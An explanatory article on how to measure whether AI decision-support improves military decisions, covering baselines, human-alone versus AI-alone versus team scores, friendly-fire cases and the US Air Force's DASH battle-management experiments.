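# Measuring whether AI help improves military decisions: baselines, speed, overrides and mission comparisons

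## What is measured when a military decision is made with AI help?

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation to accept, change or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Armed forces use decision-support systems to identify objects in sensor data, match weapons to targets and draft plans. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists among the systems now in use Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data, and the American Maven Smart System, which helps to find targets. According to the paper, US Central Command reportedly used Maven in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take.

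A figure for how fast information moved doesn't show whether commanders made better decisions. To find that out, evaluators have to compare the same kind of decision made with and without the software, and score both in the same way. The baseline is the performance against which they compare the people using the AI, and the choice of baseline can change the result. Before making any comparison, evaluators have to specify what the decision is, who makes it, how long that person has and what would count as getting it right.

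### Three decisions

On a warship, the commanding officer decides whether an approaching aircraft is friendly or hostile, with advice from the crew of the combat information centre, the room that holds the ship's sensor displays. They use radar tracks, replies to Identification Friend or Foe (a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically) and positions that ships and aircraft share over the Link 16 data network. The time available depends on the approaching object's speed and distance, and an incoming missile may leave a minute or less. The decision has a factually correct answer, the aircraft's identity, even if nobody on the ship can see it.

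On the night of 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg mistakenly fired two missiles within about a minute at two American F/A-18 jets in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation. The ship's systems listed the jets as "unknown". The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that Link 16 had failed repeatedly in the preceding hours, and that the crew on watch did not know their friend-or-foe system was not working. Neither outlet reports that an AI recommendation played a part, but software using the same inputs would have had the same gaps in its information.

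Kahn and colleagues set up the same decision so that they could count the results. They showed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Three features determined the answer: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. The cadets completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received advice that the experimenters said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could keep their answer or change it.

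Another kind of decision is choosing a weapon for a known target, which the US Air Force calls "match effectors" (an effector is a weapon or any other means of acting on a target). The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) defines the task as determining the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. (The Pentagon has used the name Department of War since 2025; older documents say Department of Defense.) Air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room, start with a target and a list of what is available, and must decide while the target is within reach. In the experiment that the article describes, software worked through roughly 20 such problems in an hour, or about three minutes each. An answer is wrong if the weapon is out of range, already committed elsewhere or too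 weak for the target. Several other answers may be acceptable, and choosing among them means weighing the chance of success against the risk to the crew and the need to keep weapons for the next target.

A course of action is a proposed plan for which forces do what, when and where. A staff drafts it from the mission, the state of its own forces, the terrain and its intelligence on the enemy. A commander then picks one version, changes it or sends it back. The deadline is when units must have their orders, which can be days away for a large ground operation. Battle managers in the air have far less time. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes a September 2025 experiment in Las Vegas that aimed to cut their decision time and give them more options.

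No fact makes one plan the right one. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the Las Vegas experiments, told the Department of War that machine-generated courses of action should help to show risk and the gains and losses in opportunity and materiel. Two sound plans can differ on all of these. The outcome of the battle doesn't show which plan was best either, because the force carries out only one and never learns how the others would have gone.

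### People, software and the two together

A full comparison has the same decisions made three ways: by people without the AI (the human-alone condition), by the AI without people (AI-alone) and by people using the AI (the team condition). An evaluator can get two of these from one sitting, as in the West Point experiment, where a cadet's answer before any advice is a human-alone decision and the answer after the advice is a team decision. The AI-alone condition was artificial, because Kahn and colleagues made the advice right or wrong at random, with about half of it correct. An evaluator can therefore use the experiment to learn how cadets treat advice, but not whether a real identification system would make them more accurate.

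Testing the software alone is cheaper than including the team condition and needs no soldiers, but it doesn't show how officers resolve disagreements with the software. As an invented example, suppose that the software identifies 90 of 100 aircraft correctly, an officer working alone identifies 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be right about 72 aircraft and both wrong about 2. They would disagree about the remaining 26, with the software right about 18 and the officer right about 8.

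The final score depends on how the officer settles those 26 disagreements, even though the software's own accuracy stays at 90. An officer who always deferred to the software would score 90. One who always chose correctly would score 98, and one who always chose wrongly would score 72, worse than working without help. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would give 85 on average, better than the officer alone but worse than the software alone.

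Automation bias means following wrong automated advice when the person could have known better, and algorithm aversion means rejecting correct automated advice. The best-known military example is a case of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

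Kahn and colleagues counted both errors among cadets in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to determine the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent) and failed to follow a right one in 229 (44.4 per cent). The second figure probably overstates their distrust of the AI, because it seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, there were about 520 easier trials with AI advice, so the 516 must be nearly all of them. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

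In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded from decades of research that a team's performance is not an aggregate of individual performances. It judged that people with AI will outperform both people alone and AI alone only if the people can predict how the AI will behave, trust it to the right degree, decide accurately based on its output, and control it in time. Testing the software by itself measures none of these conditions.

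### Four measures at three levels

Evaluators record time, accuracy, workload and outcome. They measure time as latency, the time between two stated events, and as throughput, the number of decisions completed in a given period. The same incident can look fast or slow depending on which events are used to measure latency. The Gettysburg launched two missiles in about a minute, which is fast. But the same night looks slow when latency is measured from the first report of the engagement to an order to stop. Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

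Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the reference answer, which the evaluators treat as correct. Workload is the mental effort and time pressure that a task puts on a person. It should be measured separately because a crew can keep up its speed and accuracy through a short trial by working harder than anyone could sustain for a whole watch. In the Air Force's weapon-matching experiment, a separate research unit, the 711th Human Performance Wing, collected workload data alongside the performance scores. Outcome is what followed from the decision, such as a target destroyed, a ship undamaged, an aircraft lost or a stock of missiles used up.

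The meaning of these measures depends on how much of the system is being tested. At the model level, evaluators test the software's output with no user present. At the task level, they test a person or crew making one kind of decision. At the mission level, they measure what a whole unit achieves over an operation. For aircraft identification, the measures could take the following forms.

| | Model | Task | Mission |
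|---|---|---|---|
| Time | From sensor data to the software's label | From first detection to the commander's decision | From the start of an attack to its defeat |
| Accuracy | Share of labels that match the reference answer | Share of the commander's identifications that match it | Share of engagements directed at hostile aircraft |
| Workload | None | Effort and time pressure during each identification | Strain on the crew over a whole watch |
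| Outcome | None | The order to fire or to hold fire | Ships and aircraft lost, missiles left |

An improvement at one level can disappear at the next. Imagine that new software cuts the time a ship's crew needs to choose a weapon from three minutes to ten seconds, and that expert judges approve of every choice. The software succeeds at the task level. But the crew can now engage everything that appears, and it uses up its long-range interceptors on cheap drones in the first hour. When cruise missiles arrive in the third hour, the ship has nothing left that can reach them. Each choice was sound for its individual target, so a test that presented the targets one at a time, with a full magazine for each, would not have revealed the problem.

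Military testing has two stages that roughly follow this ladder. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications while engineers are still building it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives guidance on this stage for AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) defines operational testing as measuring whether representative users can accomplish a mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the procedures for operational testing of AI.

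### Where the right answer comes from

Measuring accuracy requires a reference answer, which the designers of a simulation have because they wrote the scenario. They must also ask whether the participant could have found that answer. In the harder West Point rounds, Kahn and colleagues completely hid one of the three identifying features. A right answer still existed, but cadets could no longer check the advice against the picture, so following bad advice was not a sign of carelessness. Kahn and colleagues therefore counted automation bias only in the easier rounds.

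At the model level, accuracy is often measured as agreement with human judgement. The Department of Defense describes supervised learning, the usual method for image recognition, as training on examples with "ground-truth" labels, so each input has a known correct output. Human labellers commonly supply those labels for photographs of vehicles or aircraft, and a model that scores 95 per cent has agreed with them 95 times in 100. If a labeller mistook a truck for a missile launcher, a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

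The department contrasts this with problems in which a model makes a sequence of choices in a changing and perhaps hostile environment. In these problems, no single choice has a known correct output. Choosing a course of action is a problem of this kind, so evaluators usually ask experienced officers to judge the plans. The judges need agreed criteria, and they should not know which plans came from the software. Disagreement among judges also limits what evaluators can conclude from the scores. If two judges commonly differ by a full point on a five-point scale, a gap of a fifth of a point between human and machine plans means little when only a handful of plans are scored. The alternative is to play the plans out in a wargame or computer simulation, which produces an outcome to score, but that outcome depends on the assumptions about the enemy built into it.

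In combat, evaluators may never learn the reference answer. The Navy learned the identity of the jets over the Red Sea because its own aircrew were in them, and a voice on the radio told the shooters to stop. The investigators also judged the commander's decision against the information he had. In the words quoted by The War Zone, it was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. This standard can give a different result from the aircraft's true identity, since a commander may fire on a friendly aircraft after doing everything the information allowed, or guess correctly on no evidence. If evaluators score only the true identity, they will blame the first commander and reward the second.

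Errors against one's own side also come to light far more reliably than others. A force that loses a jet will investigate, but it may never hear from anyone about a strike on a building that held no enemy. Counts of known mistakes in war are therefore a poor substitute for an error rate. Even the known cases take time to resolve. A US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", in a statement carried by CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That assessment is preliminary, and Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) reports that a full investigation is under way. The Navy took about a year to publish its findings on the Gettysburg.

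## What should the human-plus-AI team be compared with?

A team's score means little until evaluators compare it with another score. Take again the officer who identifies 80 of 100 aircraft correctly alone and the software that identifies 90, and suppose that the officer scores 86 when using the software. That is 6 points more than the officer scored alone, but 4 points less than the software would have scored with nobody to overrule it. A supplier could truthfully report that the tool cut the officer's errors by 30 per cent (from 20 to 14), and a critic could truthfully reply that the officer raised the software's errors by 40 per cent (from 10 to 14).

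The officer and the software agreed on 72 right answers, so the officer must have settled 14 of the 26 disagreements correctly. Always accepting the software's answer would have settled 18 correctly.

### Six baselines and the questions they answer

Evaluators can choose among at least six baselines. The scores in this table are invented, and the team scores 86 throughout.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Baseline score | Team's result |
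|---|---|---|---|
| Same crew without the tool | Does the tool help these people? | 80 | 6 points better |
| Similar crew with the old equipment | Is the new equipment better than what it replaces? | 82 | 4 points better |
| Past performance | Have results improved since the tool arrived? | 75 | 11 points better |
| Written requirement | Did the supplier deliver what the contract demands? | 85 | Passes by 1 point |
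| AI alone | Does the human add anything to the software? | 90 | 4 points worse |
| The better of human alone and AI alone | Does combining them beat using only one? | 90 | 4 points worse |

Comparing the same crew with and without AI removes differences in talent between people, but the crew still benefits on its second set of problems from practice on the first.

When an armed force is deciding whether to buy a new system, the natural baseline is a crew with the old equipment. DOT&E's *Baseline Evaluation*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, recommends comparing what units accomplish with the new and old systems, as well as checking the new system against its requirements. Testers should try to match the mission, the terrain, the time available, and the size, organisation and capability of both the enemy and the friendly force across the two conditions.

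This comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed, which may include more than the AI. A new tool can come with better screens and a faster data link, and those alone might have helped a crew as much. The National Research Council's *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation* raised a similar problem with the US Army's test of the Stryker armoured vehicle, because the Army was introducing a new kind of brigade at the same time. The council suggested running some trials with the vehicle's situation-awareness functions, which show crews where forces are, degraded or switched off. For an AI tool, the equivalent is to test a third crew that has the new screens and data but sees no recommendations.

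Comparing the human-plus-AI team with past performance avoids the need for a second crew on the day of the test. The Army's Task Force XXI experiment used three rotations at the National Training Center, where brigades fight mock battles, to establish how units normally perform. The often repeated claim that 20 people with AI can do targeting work that once took 2,000 is also a comparison with the past, but with far less control over what else had changed.

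A written requirement may be set too low. If the requirement is 85, the team in the example passes, but the pass doesn't show that the software alone would have passed by more. A system can also miss its requirement and still be much better than the old one.

The last two baselines are the same in the table because the AI outscores the officer. If the AI scored only 70 alone, a team at 78 would beat it and still do worse than the officer working without it. Comparing the team with the better of the two is therefore the stricter test, though it can be too strict in small trials. Suppose an officer and an AI each have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and each works through 20 problems. Chance will usually put one of them ahead, and the higher of their two scores will average about 85 per cent. A team whose true accuracy was also 80 per cent would then appear, on average, to have lost 5 points.

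SERC (2025), a Pentagon-funded university research centre, included both single-partner baselines in a simulation of route planning among roadside bombs. In one baseline the AI classifies the roads and picks the route, and in the other a human does all the classifying. SERC compared these with two ways of sharing the work, in which the AI either recommends a route that the human can override or lists possible routes for the human to choose from. The measures include travel time, bombs hit, and both kinds of classification error.

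### What pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers searched for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74 of 5,126 papers, which reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They put different kinds of score on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around their average), with a correction for small samples.

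Human-plus-AI teams did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The 80/90/86 example has the same pattern, with the team scoring above the person alone but below the tool alone.

The result varied by task. Teams did 0.27 worse than the better partner when participants chose among a fixed set of options. They did 0.19 better when participants created open-ended work such as text or images, but that figure comes from only 34 comparisons and is statistically compatible with no gain. The result varied more with which partner was stronger alone. Teams did 0.54 worse than the better partner when that was the AI, and 0.46 better when it was the human.

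Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. They hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

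The gain of 0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. The average loss may be out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues' review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same three researchers' earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, extract the numbers and update the results. By 26 October 2026 it held 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed outlying experiments. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so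 errors by the agents may remain. The loss comes from just 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the gain, so roughly seven experiments in eight did not establish whether the AI would have done better by itself.

Research on cancer imaging, a civilian task close to the analysis of surveillance images, has the same gap. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies in which clinicians read scans with and without AI. With AI, clinicians found 79 per cent of cancers instead of 66, and correctly cleared 87 per cent of the other cases instead of 82, although the review reports that the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. The pooled comparison is only with clinicians alone, not with AI alone. A meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, did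 look for teams that outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone, and found them less often than expected.

A human-AI team can still outperform both partners when the AI is stronger than the person. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, the people were right 55.5 per cent of the time and the language model GPT-4o 71 per cent, and people who could converse with GPT-4o did better than either. The paper also applied its method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice and an explanation but could not reply. Those teams also beat both partners on average, but they did worse than people who had no AI on every item that the AI got wrong. A display that recommends a weapon and gives a reason is closer to this one-way advice than to a conversation.

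The civilian evidence applies only partly to armed forces. Identifying aircraft and matching weapons to targets are choices among fixed options, while drafting a course of action is closer to creation. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in military decision support. So a force whose software outperforms its officers at weapon matching has some reason to expect that officers using the software will do worse than the software alone. It can't predict the size of that loss from the averages, because results varied widely between experiments. The participants also included crowdworkers, students and doctors, whereas a ship's crew shares its decisions among several trained people while an enemy tries to deceive its sensors. Every military trial should therefore measure the AI alone rather than rely on the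 civilian results.

### When to keep a human who lowers the average

Law or policy may require a person to be involved. The National Academies cite a 2012 Pentagon directive that autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so it doesn't necessarily mean approving each shot. Where a rule does require an officer's approval, AI alone isn't an option, and the relevant figure for a purchase is the team's 6-point gain over the officer alone. The 4-point loss relative to AI alone is still useful to designers as a measure of what better displays or training might recover.

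Evaluators can't tell from accuracy scores whether such a rule is achieving its purpose. They need evidence that the officer really decides. According to the National Academies, a NATO working group listed five conditions for this: freedom to choose, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. Evaluators can check each condition in a trial.

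Rare but disastrous errors are another reason to keep the officer even when the team scores lower than the software alone. Suppose the software makes 10 errors and the team makes 14. Three of the software's errors and one of the team's label a friendly aircraft as hostile, and the rest let a hostile aircraft through. If the first kind of error is *w* times as bad as the second, the software's errors add up to 3*w* + 7 and the team's to *w* + 13. The totals are equal when *w* is 3. Anyone who thinks that firing on a friendly aircraft is more than three times as bad as letting a hostile one through should keep the officer.

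A difference of 3 against 1 could easily be luck. To detect a fall from 3 per cent to 1 per cent with conventional reliability, evaluators would need about 770 aircraft in each condition. They can use fewer if they include many friendly aircraft that are easy to misidentify, as long as they don't present the result as an everyday error rate.

A person can only catch rare errors by checking, and checking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a fully rational person will accept advice whenever

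P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty),

where the reward is for a correct decision and the penalty for a wrong one. If reward and penalty each count as 1 and the effort as 0.2, an officer who would be right 85 per cent of the time accepts software that is right 76 per cent of the time. Higher stakes shrink this margin and time pressure widens it. An officer's presence in the control room is therefore no evidence of a safeguard. Evaluators need to count the serious errors that officers actually stop.

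The third common argument is that people cope better with unfamiliar cases, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which teams did not beat the AI alone on three difficult tasks, even with examples unlike those the AI had trained on. But Riedl and Weidmann found that people conversing with an AI scored higher than they did alone, even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining doctors and AI systems did better than doctors or AI systems alone on more than 2,100 written cases, because the two made different errors. To make this argument for a military tool, evaluators should score the unfamiliar cases separately and show that the team beats the software on them. They should also compare the team with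 unaided officers on the cases the software gets wrong, since one-way advice did harm on such cases.

### How a baseline becomes too weak or too strong

Anything that makes the comparison crew perform worse makes the tool look better. If the crew without the tool was one person short and near the end of a night watch, it might score 72 instead of 80. The tool's apparent gain would then rise from 6 points to 14, even though the software had not changed.

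Differences in practice can bias the comparison in either direction. If a crew has used the old procedure for years and the new tool for one afternoon, the tool will probably look worse than it is. After a year of daily use, the bias may reverse. Holstein and colleagues warn that expertise can erode when people follow AI advice, so officers who switch the tool off for a test may score lower than they did before they started using it.

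If the software receives a clean digital feed while the comparison crew copies positions from a radio, the trial partly tests the feed. Giving both sides perfect data makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how the team copes when data links fail, as Link 16 did on the Gettysburg.

The Army's first plan for the Stryker test put the Stryker trials and the baseline trials at different times of year, so a seasonal effect could have been mistaken for an effect of the vehicle. The National Research Council's *Operational Test Design and Evaluation of the Interim Armored Vehicle* urged the Army to run them close together in time and warned about player learning and an imbalance between day and night. It proposed separate groups of players for the two systems and for the enemy each one faced. Alternatively, teams could swap systems between trials to even out differences in training, fatigue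 and competence. The Army moved the trials closer together and used separate teams.

Testers warn against using a "golden crew", an unusually skilled, hand-picked crew, because ordinary crews may not repeat its results. Giving the new tool to a golden crew and the old equipment to an average one is unfair, but using golden crews on both sides is also misleading. Riedl and Weidmann found that AI helped the least able people most and narrowed the gap in skill by about 59 per cent, so a trial with experts could understate what ordinary crews would gain. If the team is instead compared with the better of the human alone and the AI alone, a trial with experts can overstate that gain. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that teams tended to beat both partners when the human was the stronger one. Officers who score 93 alone might therefore form a team that beats both partners when they work with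 software that scores 90, while officers who score 80 might not.

Picking people for their unaided skill doesn't reliably find the best users of AI. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that solo ability leaves at least 38 per cent of the variation in people's ability to work with AI unexplained. It is safer to draw crews at random from the units that will receive the tool, and not to let the supplier's engineers operate it.

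### What a report must state about its baseline

A bare figure, such as the 48 per cent that humans scored in the Air Force's trials, can't be judged without knowing who produced it and under what conditions. A report on any trial should give:

- how many people and crews took part, how the evaluators chose them, and how much experience they had with the task, the old method and the new tool
- the staffing, equipment and data that each side had, including anything that failed
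- the order of the conditions, the time of day and the hours that people had already worked
- who chose the test cases, how many there were, and how many were unfamiliar or beyond the software
- the time limit and scoring rule, and whether they were the same for everyone
- the source and date of any past figure or written requirement, and what it counted
- whether the evaluators fixed the baseline before they saw the results
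- the scores of people alone, AI alone and the team on the same cases, with serious errors listed separately
- the margin of uncertainty: if one group of officers scored 80 on 100 aircraft without the tool and another scored 86 on 100 with it, the tool's true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 16

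## What did the US Air Force's planning experiments show?

The 48 per cent comes from a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which the US Air Force began in Las Vegas in April 2025. In each two-week sprint, companies write AI tools for air battle managers, who test them in simulated combat. The Air Force held three sprints in 2025, each on a different decision, and in May 2026 it combined the three kinds of tool in a larger trial called MASH.

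| Trial | Task for the software | Who wrote the tools | Who used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommend what to do about an object | Four companies and a military team | US and Canadian battle managers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Six companies and a military team | US Air Force battle managers |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | Six companies and a military team | US, Canadian and British operators |
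| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Six companies and a military team | US Air Force and Space Force operators |

### How a sprint works

The Air Force picks each task from its Transformational Model, which breaks command and control into separate decisions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* reports 52 decisions, including 13 in battle management. The three tasks in the table are done in sequence, and the answer to the first becomes the input to the second.

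Battle managers first work through a scenario with the equipment they use at their home stations, which gives the Air Force its baseline. The companies watch, write their software and try it in similar scenarios, revising it in response to the battle managers' comments. The organisers see this as an experiment rather than a test. "In a test, people go in expecting to pass," Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz of the host squadron said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*.

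The Air Force uses the sprints to work out what software to ask companies to build. Changing a tool every day suits that purpose, but it makes the tool's effect harder to measure, because by the final run the developers have fitted their software to this kind of scenario.

The Air Force had tried a one-week version in September 2024, with eight companies and a military team. The U.S. Air Force's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (2024) lists speed, correctness, completeness and user experience among the things the organisers considered. Completeness meant that a tool considered every available asset and didn't ignore good options. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the programme, said the early results exceeded human ability but that the data did not yet support final conclusions.

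### The first sprint: faster decisions and more options

The tools in the first sprint recommended actions ranging from attacking an object to rescuing or resupplying it. Henley (2025) gives the Air Force's own account of the results in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. When people used the tools, their average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, while its errors were "on par with human error".

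Only the seven-fold figure clearly describes people using the tools, while the others describe what the software produced. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported the doubling as an increase in the problems that humans could address. That is a stronger claim than the Air Force's wording supports, because someone still has to read and accept each solution.

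An equal error rate can also mean more errors. If people produce 10 solutions and 2 are wrong, software that produces 30 with the same error rate gets 6 wrong. The crew has 24 good options instead of 8, but it also has to find three times as many bad ones.

The battle managers did the unaided run first and the run with the tools second, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed, though probably not all of a sevenfold change. The Air Force could have measured the effect of practice by giving another crew two unaided runs.

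### The second sprint: 6,000 solutions

In the weapon-matching sprint, the software gave battle managers a ranked list of weapons, often with an explanation of the ranking. The Department of War reports that the software responded in under 10 seconds and generated 30 times more options than people alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem.

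One company's recommendations were valid only about 70 per cent of the time. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. The Air Force did not test a repaired version, so the higher figure is an estimate. At 70 per cent validity, about 90 options in a list of 300 would be invalid. No battle manager can read 300 options in three minutes, so the important figure is how often the top few are valid, which the Air Force hasn't published.

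The speed figures don't agree. Ohlund said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the programme, said the software produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. By his account, the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan, the figure that Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used. His numbers also imply about a threefold increase in options, not a thirty-fold one. The officers were probably counting different things, and the Air Force has not explained what each one counted.

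Claude was more guarded about the plans' quality than the official announcement was. He said they "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for use in cloudy weather. Mistakes like this are hard to spot because the rest of the plan may be sensible. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Claude concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person will have to check the plans.

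Claude's remarks are consistent with the claim of equal accuracy, since people make mistakes too. But a battle manager might catch a colleague's familiar kind of mistake more easily than an unusual one made by the software. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers in the sprints arose because the Air Force had supplied no weather data.

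The people in the comparison were also at a disadvantage. The scenario included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems.

### The third sprint: 97 per cent against 48

The task in the third sprint was to produce complete courses of action. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. The simulation could not fully model weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield.

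According to the U.S. Air Force, the AI systems could generate plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard. Ohlund described the software as up to 90 per cent faster, but going from 19 minutes to less than one would cut the time by about 95 per cent, so the figures may come from different measurements.

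The published results compare people alone with AI alone. They include no score for people using the tools, although the series is about human-machine teaming. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the operators a foundation to build on. The operators therefore had more work to do after the software finished, which the figure of under a minute excludes. Their changes could also have raised or lowered the 97 per cent figure, just as an officer's choices can raise or lower the software's score in aircraft identification.

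Ohlund described several other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training. Most of the operators knew air operations, but the problems also involved other kinds of forces, and they had an hour to solve them. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

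The operators also worked without their usual data. They normally use classified networks that hold real performance figures, but getting new software approved for those networks can take months, so the Air Force used unclassified approximations instead. This allowed six companies to take part, but it gave the operators another unfamiliar thing to learn.

The operators and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's broad intentions to spreadsheets showing how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Under pressure, the operators often forgot or misremembered what they had read. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The developers of the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written passages so that their software could use them. No public account mentions similar help for the operators. A fairer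 trial would have given the operators a one-page summary of the weapons and their ranges.

The stress was also deliberate. Ohlund wanted a realistic setting in which operators had to decide at once, rather than "just sitting there waiting to solve a problem". That is a good reason, because a force needs to know how its staff perform in a hurry. But in a real operation, hurried staff would usually have their own data and more familiar problems, so the 48 per cent figure doesn't show how often battle managers' ordinary plans fail.

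Breaking Defense points out that the tools had no military education or experience to draw on either. If software handles unfamiliar problems and many new documents better than people do, that is a real advantage, since both are common in war. But Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

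### What counts as a valid plan

The Air Force has not published its definition of "viable and tactically valid". Presumably, a viable plan is one that forces could carry out with the fuel, weapons and time they have, and a tactically valid plan is one that an experienced officer would consider sound. Evaluators can check much of a plan's viability with a map and a table of ranges. Tactical validity is a matter of judgement, and the Air Force has not said who judged the plans or whether they knew which ones came from software.

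Both scores are pass rates, so a dull plan that works counts as much as an excellent one. A tool could score 97 per cent by always proposing safe, obvious plans. People who tried more ambitious plans might fail more often and still produce the best one.

The score is also a share of plans and not a share of problems. Suppose, as in Claude's account of the second sprint, that a crew drafts three plans for each problem. If each plan has a 48 per cent chance of being valid, and the crew's mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one is valid is

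1 − 0.52³ ≈ 0.86, or 86 per cent.

But if the crew has misread the briefing, that mistake may ruin all three plans, and the chance of at least one valid plan stays close to 48 per cent. The published score would be the same in both cases, but the commander would be much better off in the first. Software can have the same weakness, because 10 versions of one idea may all depend on the same wrong number. Evaluators should also report how many problems had at least one valid plan, and how often the commander chose one.

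### The best of six tools

The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published the scores of the others. The highest of several scores exaggerates performance because it is usually partly due to luck.

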